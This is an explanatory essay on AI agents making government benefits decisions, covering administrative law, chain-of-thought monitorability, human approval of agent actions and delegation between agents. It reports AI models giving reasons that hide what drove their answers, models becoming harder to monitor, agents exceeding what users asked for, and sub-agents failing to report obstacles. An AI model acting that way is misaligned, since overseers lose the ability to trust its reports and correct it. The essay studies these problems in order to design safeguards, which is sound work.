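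Courts still apply this duty to disclose, but it has a weaker legal basis than the others. The Act doesn't mention data, and Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, argued in 2008 that courts had added the requirement themselves, which *Vermont Yankee* forbids.

Machine learning could make disclosure less useful even where the law requires it. Bell imagines an agency that finds that lorry drivers' accidents correlate with their credit scores, certain genetic markers and a family history of alcohol abuse. If the agency could defend a licensing rule based on this correlation by showing that it had built the algorithm properly, critics would have to prove that the correlation was a coincidence or work out for themselves what caused it.

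The public might never get to comment on the manager's prompt and settings. Bell distinguishes rules with the force of law from guidance, which an agency uses to direct its own staff. An agency can usually issue guidance without public comment, but it can't win a case merely by showing that someone broke that guidance. Instructions to an AI agent look more like guidance. If they are, the claimant could still argue that the demand was unfair under the statute, but she would have had no chance to object to the instructions before the agency used them on her.

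### The question judges answer for themselves

Judges don't need a substitute for an agency's expertise when the dispute is over what a statute means, because interpreting statutes is their own field. From 1984, they nonetheless accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Fishing companies challenged that practice after a federal agency made them pay for the observers their herring boats had to carry. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide for themselves what the law means. They may still find an agency's experience persuasive.

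The Court accepted that Congress sometimes gives agencies discretion through words such as "reasonable" or "appropriate", and "fair" could be another. If so, a judge would decide the limits of fairness, and the agency could choose within them.

Whether an adult daughter's wages count as household income is more likely to be a question of law. The judge would not have to defer to the agency's answer, and it is hard to see why she would have to defer to a program's. But the judge can correct the program's answer only if someone notices that the program has answered the question.

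### What another check is worth

None of these checks gives the claimant a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) is the leading case on when the Constitution requires a hearing before the government stops paying someone.

George Eldridge received disability benefits for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him it thought his disability had ended. He disputed this in writing, but his benefits stopped. He could have a hearing afterwards and receive the missed benefits if he won, but he argued that he was entitled to a hearing before they stopped.

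The Court weighed three things: the private interest at stake, the risk of error under the existing procedure together with the probable value of a further safeguard, and the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard. Justice Powell, writing for the majority, rejected Eldridge's claim. Disability decisions usually depended on medical reports, and doctors can explain their findings well in writing. The agency had also given Eldridge its tentative reasons, a summary of the evidence and a chance to reply before it stopped the payments. An agency that sends demands without any of these steps would have trouble relying on the ruling.

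To illustrate the weighing with invented figures, suppose a benefits agency sends 100,000 demands, 2% of them are wrong, and each wrong demand costs the claimant $1,500. A human check costs $12 a case and catches 70% of the errors.

- Wrong demands: 100,000 × 0.02 = 2,000
- Errors caught: 2,000 × 0.70 = 1,400
- Losses prevented: 1,400 × $1,500 = $2.1 million
- Cost of checking: 100,000 × $12 = $1.2 million

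The check prevents $900,000 more in losses than it costs. It would break even if it caught 40% of the errors, or if it caught 70% but only about 1.1% of the demands were wrong.

But an agency seldom knows its error rate. The parties in *Mathews* offered reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on whether they counted all decisions or only certain appealed ones, and Powell treated neither figure as decisive. If one in ten of the people wrongly billed in the example appealed and won, the agency would see 200 reversals and might conclude that its error rate was 0.2%. The check would then seem to prevent only $210,000 in losses while costing $1.2 million.

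The sum also leaves out errors in claimants' favor. If reviewers wrongly stopped 1% of the 98,000 correct demands, the public would lose $1.47 million, which is more than the surplus. Powell recognized this kind of cost, because money spent on people who don't qualify may leave less for those who do. Using the agency's own budget would bias the comparison the other way, against the check. When a claimant pays money she doesn't owe, the agency gains what she loses, so its accounts would show the check costing $1.2 million to run and another $2.1 million in lost income.

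Averages also hide where the errors are. Suppose 1,200 of the 2,000 mistakes fall among 10,000 people with irregular pay. Checking only their files would cost $120,000 and prevent $1.26 million in losses. Checking the other 90,000 would cost $1.08 million and prevent only $840,000 in losses, so on cost alone they would go unchecked, including 800 people who were wrongly billed. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a report for the federal body that studies administrative procedure, makes the related criticism that risk assessments for government AI are better suited to structural harms than to individual ones, and to harms that are easy to predict and count.

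Losing $1,500 also hurts some households more than others. Powell thought a disabled worker was likely to need the money less than someone on welfare, and the Court had required a hearing before welfare benefits were cut off in a 1970 case. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and that the whole family had slept in one bed after their furniture was repossessed, hardships that back pay doesn't undo.

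As Powell noted, the social security statute barred the government from recovering overpayments from anyone "without fault" if doing so would be "against equity and good conscience", a standard close to the invented statute's "where recovery is fair". Three years after *Mathews*, in *Califano v. Yamasaki*, the Supreme Court read that statute to require an oral hearing before officials withheld money from people who had asked for this exemption. Deciding whether someone was at fault often means judging whether she is telling the truth, and officials can do that better if they meet her.

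Software also changes the calculation, because mistakes by a single program tend to share a cause. Checking a random sample of 500 demands would cost $6,000 and should turn up about ten errors, which might expose a wrong setting that affects thousands of files. AI could also make each check cheaper. If it cut the cost from $12 to $3 without making reviewers miss more errors, checking every demand would pay for itself at an error rate of about 0.3%. An agency that automates to save money therefore has a weaker excuse for refusing further safeguards.

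### What the agency would have to keep

When a caseworker makes a decision, her file contains most of the record. An agency that uses an AI agent would need to store each output, the documents and data the agent retrieved, and any changes staff made. It would also need to keep the system's instructions, settings and version for auditors.

The instructions matter even if the agency also keeps the model's reasoning. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined cases in which models were supposed to stay faithful to a source. With the kind of source most likely to cause trouble, Claude Sonnet gave reasons for not doing the task as instructed in 65.1% of its reasoning, for example by concluding that the source was misinformation. A reader who saw only that reasoning might think it responsible, and would need the original instruction to see that the model had replaced the task with a different one.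 GPT-4o, an older model, more often departed from the task without mentioning it, while DeepSeek-V3 was faithful 81.3% of the time.

To satisfy hard look review, the stored reasons would have to address this household's rent and wages rather than repeat a standard paragraph. A judge applying *Loper Bright* would want a list of the legal questions the agent had settled, such as whose income to count. Outsiders who wanted to challenge the data, as the fish processor did, would need the test results and an account of how the agency labelled its old files. Bell notes that the agency may be allowed to withhold some of this if a company owns the system.

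The agency may not be able to get all of the model's reasoning either. Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer, but *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI vendors offer, found that OpenAI gave customers summaries instead of the original text. Anthropic also offered a summarised version, and as of May 2026 some of its models left the reasoning out by default. If the record contains only a summary, the court can't tell what is missing.

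### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

When a human official writes down her reasons before anybody has complained, the timing is useful evidence that they led to her decision, because she doesn't yet know which reasons she will need. The timing is weaker evidence when a program can produce a plausible justification in seconds. Pasquale recounts that Nevada planned to have a Google system draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals, with a human referee reviewing and signing them, and hoped to cut the time from three hours to five minutes. The reasons would exist on the day of the decision, as *Chenery* requires, but that alone wouldn't show that they had led to it.

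Pasquale concludes that in many cases a person should have to articulate the reasons for a decision. He argues that a language model only predicts words, and that American law's emphasis on explanation calls for thought as well as a rationale. Caputo was more optimistic in 2025. He suggested that reading a model's chain of thought (the text it writes before answering) and studying its internal workings could give a fuller guarantee than human agencies do.

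OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's chains of thought can be far more effective for detecting misbehaviour than watching its actions and outputs alone. But chains of thought are incomplete. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models often used a hint that researchers had put in the question to choose their answer, without mentioning it in their reasoning. Another study in that review found that models may keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

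*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes several ways a model's written reasoning can fail to show how it reached its answer. The model may reach the answer first and justify it afterward, which *Chenery* forbids an agency to do. It may need to write something to work out the answer, even though the words don't describe that work. Or the wording may carry information that a human reader can't see.

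*Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports studies in which a model's stated reasoning tended to be more faithful when the model needed it to get the answer right. A capable model probably doesn't need to write anything to compare two incomes for a routine benefits decision, so its stated reasons could be least reliable in the easy cases that make up most of an agency's workload.

Newer models need written reasoning, or chain of thought, less. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues studied why by measuring how much models can do without it and how far models can control what appears in it. Models did more without written reasoning when their initial training had made them better at predicting text, and some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good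 results, and training on text written by other models could both increase models' control over their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both measurements imperfect stand-ins for what a monitor can detect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor by reading their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

In December the British government's AI Security Institute also reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in the models it tested before release. OpenAI disclosed a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, according to Davies and Bearman. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning remained legible.

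The trend isn't uniform. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. They also cite an outside study of 18 leading models, which presents evidence that models' explanations of themselves help predict what they will do. None of the three leading American developers publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, and most of the results come from private evaluations that outsiders can't easily repeat. The research also doesn't cover benefits decisions, so an agency can't use it to estimate how often its own letters would give the wrong reason.

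How much a wrong reason matters depends on the rule. If the rule uses only income, repayment and rent, anyone can redo the subtraction, and what went on inside the model matters little. Under a standard such as "fair", the facts may support either result. Bell makes this point about close cases, where an agency can often justify whichever decision it chooses. We then learn little from a convincing explanation, because the model could have written an equally convincing one for the opposite outcome.

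### Running the decision again

People can check a model in a way they can't check an official, by giving it the same file again. Suppose the claimant phoned the agency on a Monday. An auditor could run her file 100 times as it stands and 100 times with the call moved to Thursday. If the model sent a demand 90 times in the first set and 20 times in the second, the day of the call influenced the result, even if the demand mentions only her income. A difference as small as 52 against 48 could easily be chance.

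Nobody can test a caseworker by giving her the same file again with one detail changed, because she would remember it. Researchers can send matched fictional files to different officials, but that shows how an office tends to decide, not why one official decided as she did.

The same method can expose an unannounced standard like the one in the labour case. Without reading the system's reasoning, the auditor could invent 1,000 households that differ only in how far the repayment would leave them short of their rent, then find the shortfall at which the system stops demanding repayment. If it stops at $150 and the agency head's rule sets the limit at zero, the system is applying a different rule.

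Davies and Bearman describe tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. One test introduces a factor that changes the answer and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. Another alters the written reasoning and checks whether the model's performance drops, as it should if the model relies on that text. They recommend using several tests, since no single one detects every kind of unfaithful reasoning.

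These tests answer part of Pasquale's objection. An official may sincerely give a reason that did not drive her decision, and a court will almost never find out. An auditor can at least establish which facts change a model's decision, so these tests are a better basis for Caputo's hope than the chain of thought.

However, testing shows only how the system tends to behave, which may not settle what happened in one claimant's case. It also covers only the factors somebody thinks to vary, and the person billed because she called on a Monday has no reason to suspect the day of the week. If the agent consulted a live database or another company's system, the auditor may be unable to recreate the data it received. The agency should also require its supplier to keep the old version of the model available for at least as long as claimants can appeal.

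The timing of the agency's tests also matters. If the agency runs the file again after the claimant sues and finds a better reason for the demand, *Chenery* still prevents it from defending the original decision with that reason. Tests run before the agency sent any letters can go into the record, and a judge can examine them much as the Supreme Court examined the reasoning about airbags. She doesn't have to understand the model to ask why the agency tested it on 5,000 households with steady wages and none with irregular pay.

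## How closely do people examine what they approve?

An agency can test the people who approve its demands as well as the model that writes them. It could slip an obviously wrong demand into a caseworker's batch and see whether she stops it. In 2026 Anthropic published a test of this kind on programmers, and most approved the planted mistake.

### Approving an AI agent's commands

Claude Code is an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it originally asked before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

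Most commands are harmless, so a careful reader might approve as many as a careless one. To see whether people catch the dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

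Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks each action and blocks those it judges risky. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands, or 89.0%. Of the 116 it missed, the testers caught six. They would have caught about 16 if their catches had been unrelated to the classifier's. They therefore seem to have been worse at spotting the commands that the classifier missed. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

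Anthropic published these results while announcing that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, and a programmer might examine a command more closely if it could delete her own files. The figures also cover only dangerous commands, so they don't show how often the testers refused harmless ones. Auto mode may do worse in practice. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone too far, auto mode's classifier let 17% through. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

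Weaker evidence from real use points the same way. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and users doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each step.

However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, according to Anthropic. A plan explains what Claude intends to do, while a single command may mean little without its context. The figure suggests that how much thought people give to an approval depends on what they are asked to approve. It doesn't prove that they catch more mistakes, since they may reject a plan merely because they prefer another approach.

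Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual actions than new users do. New users let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and they give it more freedom as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's research.

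These users may have switched from checking each action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in. But someone who approves each action can refuse it when asked and so has less need to interrupt, which means the increase in interruptions may not reflect closer supervision. The figures also don't show whether people interrupt at the right moments.

By June 2026, nearly half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had also written rules that in practice let it run almost any command without asking for approval. The 97% approval rate therefore leaves out the many commands that ran under these rules.

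### Cigna's batch denials

In 2023 ProPublica reported on a similar habit among doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna had a list, called PXDX, of the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. When a claim didn't match the list, a computer marked it for denial, and company doctors signed off on these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said signing off on 50 took 10 seconds.

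Internal documents showed that the doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Spending five minutes on each would have taken her more than five years of full-time work.

The former executive who helped develop the system said Cigna wanted it because properly reviewing a claim could cost a few hundred dollars. The company had found it cheaper to pay many small claims than to examine them. The requirement that a doctor review each denial had therefore protected patients partly because reviews were expensive. Once a doctor could sign hundreds of denials in a minute, Cigna could afford to reject claims it used to pay. For one nerve test, it expected to reject 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim.

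Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test necessary, seven months after he had taken it. One case can't show how often the denials were wrong. Neither can the 1.2-second average, since a crude list may still be right about most claims.

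Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the review happens only after treatment, so the review denies nobody care, and that most patients pay nothing extra even when Cigna denies the claim (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna argued that because doctors used the system, it had kept its insurance plans' promise that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Judge Dale Drozd disagreed in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language. He also thought that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request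 could not even oversee the algorithm, as a California law on medical decisions would require.

At that stage the judge had to accept the patients' allegations as true, so he did not find that Cigna's doctors had worked this way. He also dismissed all the patients' claims for unpaid benefits, because they had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatment. Three of them could not challenge the system at all, since Cigna produced evidence that the system had not handled their insurance claims and they had no evidence that it had. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PXDX is an "algorithm", but that label shouldn't matter much to a patient whose plan promised a doctor's decision.

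The case is more than three years old but still at a relatively early stage. The *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) left two named plaintiffs. Later in August, the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which proposed that the plaintiffs ask by 29 October to represent a wider class of patients and that arguments over the request run until March 2027. By the time of that filing, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, which may eventually show in more detail than an average can what its doctors looked at.

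### Medicare's rule that a clinician must confirm a denial

The US government now requires a person to confirm denials in one of its own programmes. In January 2026 Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme mainly for older people, began a pilot called WISeR in six states. It covers a few kinds of treatment that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as electrical nerve stimulation. Doctors can ask for approval in advance or have the claim reviewed before payment. Private companies use AI to help assess the requests.

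CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, says in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that the technology may not refuse a request by itself and that a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. The treating doctor may resubmit a refused request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a reviewer, who may then learn something the first submission left out.

The companies earn a percentage of the savings from their reviews, so each clinician who reviews a refusal works for a business that profits from it. CMS has tried to counter this by auditing the companies, cutting their pay for inaccurate decisions and taking back the payment when a patient wins an appeal. Taking back payments may not deter much, so the audits would have to provide most of the deterrent. If a company earned $500 for each wrongful refusal and one patient in ten appealed and won, it would still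 keep an average of $450.

*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that, in letters from January to March, CMS questioned four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork or patterns of denials. The digital-rights group EFF sued to obtain records about the programme, and argues that an AI recommendation may sway the clinician who is supposed to check it. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of those records as showing widespread delays and denials and reports of harm to patients. EFF is a critic of the programme, and complaints can't establish how many refusals were wrong.

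The best figures on WISeR's effects come from a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett in *JAMA*, summarised in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026). In the programme's first six months, epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% in the six WISeR states relative to other states, and the other targeted treatments fell by about 20%. Use of treatments outside the programme didn't change significantly. This is good evidence that WISeR reduced the care it targeted, but it doesn't show how closely clinicians examined the refusals they approved. The same fall could have occurred if clinicians reviewed cases carefully, if they confirmed every refusal without reading it, or if doctors stopped asking for approval.

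WISeR may end before anyone finds out. It faces possible repeal after a determination by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

### How much attention each decision can get

Before an agency promises that a person will check every decision, it can work out how much time the person will have for each one. Suppose the benefits agency's system makes 10,000 decisions a day about whether to recover an overpayment, and 20 reviewers each work 420 minutes a day. Together they have 8,400 minutes, or about 50 seconds per decision.

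That might be enough to compare two numbers on a screen, but reading a lease and several payslips could easily take eight minutes. Checking every case at that pace would take about 190 reviewers. Each of the 20 would also see 500 cases a day, and Anthropic's testers were catching only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 requests. Benefits reviewers might do better, but the agency shouldn't assume they will.

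With the same 20 people, the agency can give each case more time by reviewing fewer of them:

| What people review | Cases a day | Time for each | What they don't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 10,000 | 50 seconds | Anything that takes longer to find |
| Only decisions to demand money | 3,000 | 2.8 minutes | Overpayments the system wrongly leaves alone |
| Only the largest demands | 1,000 | 8.4 minutes | Smaller demands that still cause hardship |
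| A random sample | 500 | 16.8 minutes | 95% of individual mistakes |

Reviewing only the demands follows the same logic as WISeR's rule on refusals. It suits an agency that would rather lose some money than bill someone unfairly, but 2.8 minutes is a short time to review a complicated household.

Reviewing the largest demands works only if size is a good guide to harm. A $200 demand can make one household miss the rent, while another can easily afford to pay $1,900. The agency could rank cases by hardship instead, but if the AI system did the ranking, a household whose income it had overestimated would appear to be at low risk of hardship and never reach a reviewer.

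A random sample doesn't depend on anyone's guess about where the mistakes are. Suppose a fault affects ten decisions a day, and reviewers check a random 5% of each day's decisions, or 500 files. The sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one faulty decision on the first day (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and about a 92% chance over five days. By then the fault has affected 50 people. Even when the sample includes a faulty decision, the reviewer still has to recognise the fault. Sampling also does little for a claimant whose file isn't in the sample.

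The agency could have reviewers spend 8.4 minutes on each of 1,000 cases, for example the 800 demands most likely to cause hardship and 200 chosen at random from the rest. It should then say openly that no person approved the other 9,000 decisions. None of these ways of saving reviewers' time is lawful if the statute requires an official to judge every case.

### Why an approval can be empty

A reviewer may approve a decision without judging it because she has no time, has no information, or can't really refuse. Fixing one of these problems does little to fix the others.

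Lack of time is the easiest problem to see, as at Cigna. The agency can hire more reviewers or send them fewer cases. It should also stop rewarding speed. Cigna's doctors received monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared the PXDX cases. But people with enough time may still not pay attention. Anthropic's testers could read each command and were free to refuse it, yet their performance fell as the requests accumulated. Habit seems to explain this better than a shortage of time, and the remedy is to ask people for approval less often, for decisions that are more likely to need their judgment.

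More time would not have helped Cigna's doctors much unless they opened the files. A reviewer who sees only "recovery recommended" can't tell a good recommendation from a bad one, even if she has an hour instead of 50 seconds. She needs to see the lease and the payslips, and to know which facts the system used and which it couldn't find. The agency could also ask her to record the household's income and rent before showing her the recommendation, so that she forms her own view first.

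More time and information don't help a reviewer whose refusal changes nothing, like the acting head of the humanities endowment or the Australian aged-care assessors who must accept a tool's result. Someone reviewing a demand letter needs legal authority to stop it, a system that holds the letter when she does, and a manager who won't count the refusal against her. If her employer profits from the demands, someone independent should review at least some of them, as the outside doctor did for van Terheyden.

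The agency can't tell from an approval rate which problem it has. The caseworker who holds back 12 of 400 demands rejects 3%, the same share that Claude Code's users reject, and she could still be missing most of the serious mistakes. The agency can't learn anything about the mistakes she approved from her notes on those 12.

An agency can test how closely its reviewers examine the demand letters they approve by planting mistakes. Suppose it adds 100 wrong demands to their batches over a month, withdraws them before mailing, and finds that reviewers stopped 14. The true catch rate could be about seven percentage points higher or lower, but the review is plainly failing. The agency could then halve some reviewers' caseloads and give others the full files. If the reviewers with fewer cases catch many more mistakes than before, they had lacked time. If the reviewers with full files improve that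 much, they had lacked information. If reviewers mark a demand as wrong and the letter goes out anyway, they lack the power to refuse.

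## What changes when AI agents delegate to other AI agents?

Planted mistakes test the caseworker at the end of the chain. By the time a letter reaches her, the manager's instruction may have passed through several AI agents without a person approving what each agent told the next. If one of them left out the exception for households that can't pay their rent, she is reviewing letters written under a different rule from the one the manager set.

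### How one agent hands work to another

In the overpayment case, the manager gives the main agent, or orchestrator, an instruction and access to the agency's systems. The orchestrator writes one brief for the sub-agent that selects cases and another for the sub-agent that sends demands. It also gives each sub-agent a credential, data that lets a program into a system. The sub-agents return short results, which the orchestrator uses to choose its next step. A sub-agent can delegate parts of its own task in the same way.

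A sub-agent that sees only its brief depends on what the orchestrator included. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which an orchestrator had other agents write software, 29 of 292 builds (9.9%) were worse because the orchestrator had a necessary detail and never passed it on. One of the resulting programs was supposed to review contracts but never read the contract. The true rate may be higher, since the researchers attributed the failure to the sub-agent whenever the detail arrived after it had written the code. In the office tasks of *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), agents with too little information either asked for more or stalled. That wastes time but is visible, whereas an agent that never hears about a detail such as the rent exception has no reason to stall.

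The orchestrator could instead pass on its entire conversation, but then the sub-agent also receives conclusions the orchestrator has since dropped. Hu (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, found that this led some smaller models to act on an outdated conclusion even when they had the correct evidence. For example, a sub-agent might use an early guess that the rent was $700 even though the file contains a lease for $1,100.

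Information can also be lost when a sub-agent reports back. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a sub-agent that couldn't open a World Bank page because the site barred automated visitors. The sub-agent didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked the same way. If a benefits sub-agent can't open a lease and returns only "no hardship found", the orchestrator can't tell whether the household is comfortable or was never checked.

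Limits may also loosen. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which "do not delete outside auth", which protects files outside one folder, becomes "clean up irrelevant files". A brief can also become too narrow. If "consider hardship" becomes "check the rent", the sub-agent considers fewer kinds of hardship and so bills more people.

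### Tying an agent to a person and a limit

Engineers can at least stop a sub-agent from using powers that nobody gave it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the protocols that already let a calendar app read someone's flight bookings. An agent would carry three digital tokens. An ID token identifies the user, as in an ordinary login, and an agent-ID token identifies the agent and can list its abilities and limitations. The third is a delegation token, which the user signs and which refers to the other two. It states what the agent may do, and when the permission expires or how a service can check whether the user has withdrawn it. The service verifies all three tokens before letting the agent in.

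South and colleagues consider limits in ordinary language too ambiguous to enforce on their own. They propose that a language model translate the user's wishes into exact permissions for particular files or databases, which the user then reviews. Two agents could do something similar. In the paper's example, a project-management agent called Alice asks an accounting agent called Bob for financial data and describes what the user has allowed. Bob replies with its interpretation of the permission, such as read-only access to two columns of the 2025 transactions, and either Alice or the user approves it.

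This could catch a misunderstanding before it causes harm. But if Alice approves, both agents may share the misunderstanding. If the user has to approve every exchange, she will probably start approving them without careful review, as Claude Code's users did.

The central rule in these designs is that no agent may pass on more authority than it holds. Engineers call this attenuation. *Bounded Agents* (2026) expresses it as a formula, in which *S* is the scope of an agent's authority:

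*S*(agent) = *S*(whoever delegated to it) ⊓ *S*(its role)

The symbol ⊓ means that the agent gets only what both scopes allow. Suppose the orchestrator may read files and send demands of up to $2,000, while the sending agent's role only allows it to send demands of up to $5,000. The sending agent can then send demands of up to $2,000 and can't read files. The surrounding software calculates this, so an agent can't widen its scope by arguing for more.

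Attenuation alone doesn't limit how much sub-agents can spend in total. An orchestrator allowed to spend $1,000 could create ten sub-agents with a limit of $1,000 each. Together they could spend $10,000, though none would have a higher limit than its parent. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, prevents this by subtracting each sub-agent's limit from the parent's remaining budget. It also sends every approval request to the human, because it doesn't allow a parent agent to approve its own sub-agent's requests.

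A system can also limit the length of the chain. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes permissions that an agent may pass on at most *K* times. Setting *K* to zero applies the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare* (a delegate cannot delegate) in software. The manager could set *K* to zero for the agent that sends demands and still let the orchestrator delegate once.

Permissions also have to end. Bucci and Lu want systems to check an agent's authority when it acts, and to refuse if they can't complete the check. A permission that was valid in the morning may be gone by the afternoon. Even with this check, the manager might withdraw a permission just as a letter goes out. Bucci and Lu recommend deciding beforehand whether an action already under way may finish, and recording what happened.

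### Who answers for the last agent in the chain

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind consider delegation chains that cross company boundaries. In their example, agent A delegates to B, which delegates part of the work to C. A has no agreement with C and may be unable to watch it, so B checks C's work and signs a statement about it. A then checks B's own work and whether B properly checked C's, and B remains responsible even if C is at fault.

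The paper warns of an "accountability vacuum" in long delegation chains, because a user can't reasonably audit an agent many steps away. It proposes "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authorization.

The first option makes sense only if a company takes responsibility for the agent, since a program has no money to pay damages and can't lose a job. It could work between a benefits agency and a contractor. If the agency runs every agent itself, no other party can take on the liability, and the only useful firebreak is for the agent to stop and ask.

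Tomašev and colleagues also found that the common protocols of early 2026 lacked much of what they wanted. A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, accepted a task as complete because the agent had marked it complete. The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a more basic weakness. A sub-agent may act with a credential that identifies the program but not the user, so nobody can connect the action to the person who authorized it. Recent proposals largely agree on the remedies, but the survey calls this agreement a shared intuition among a few early sources rather than a settled consensus.

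### What a perfect record would prove

Suppose the benefits agency adopts all of this. The claimant's lawyer could trace her letter through valid signatures, all the way back to the manager, who let the orchestrator send demands of up to $2,000. The orchestrator passed that power to the sending agent, which sent a demand for $1,900 at 10:42, before the permission expired.

None of this shows that any agent compared the repayment with her rent. Bucci and Lu accept that a system can stay within its technical authorization and still do something that the person who granted it didn't intend. The record would establish who approved what, but not how carefully anyone considered it. The same would have been true of the paperwork in the wiretap cases if it had been accurate.

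The mailing system could enforce the rent rule by blocking any demand unless the file contains a rent figure and the household can still pay that rent, but nobody can write a similar condition for "fair". Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents should delegate only work whose result someone can verify, and should keep splitting a task until each part can be verified. Splitting the question of fairness produces some easily verified sums about rent and income, but the judgement about fairness remains as hard to verify as before, and each split adds hand-offs.

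### What ten hand-offs do to an instruction

Suppose, as before, that each hand-off independently keeps the instruction intact 95% of the time. The instruction is still intact about 77% of the time after five hand-offs (0.95⁵) and about 60% of the time after ten (0.95¹⁰).

Suppose one check compares the instruction with the manager's original, repairs 90% of errors and never introduces new ones. If the check comes after the tenth hand-off, it repairs most of the 40% that went wrong, and the instruction is correct about 96% of the time. Without a check, each hand-off would have to be 99.6% reliable to do as well. If the check comes after the fifth hand-off, the instruction is correct only 76% of the time, because the five remaining hand-offs can introduce errors that go unchecked. A single check is therefore most useful just before the letter goes out.

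The 95% is an assumption, but Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, estimated from 1,012 records of AI agents working together that about 93.9% of the briefs one agent wrote for another produced work that stayed on target. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses 97% to illustrate the same formula.

| Instruction survives each hand-off | After 5 | After 10 | After 10, with a final check |
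|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 86% | 74% | 97% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 96% |
| 93.9% | 73% | 53% | 95% |

Rong He's estimate is probably a little low, since agents that get into trouble repeat steps and produce extra hand-offs. The records also give only limited support to the idea that hand-offs fail independently. If they did, longer chains would fail more often, but the evidence for this came mostly from one of the five agent systems in the data. In three others, more than half of the failures seemed unrelated to the number of hand-offs.

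Independence is especially doubtful when every agent runs on the same model. Suppose 5% of instructions contain a phrase that the model always misreads, and it makes no other mistakes. An instruction then survives 95% of the time whether there are two hand-offs or ten, which is much better than the formula predicts. But a checker running on that model would misread the same phrase, so it would not catch the error. An agency should therefore be wary of letting one copy of a model check another.

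### When a requirement becomes a suggestion

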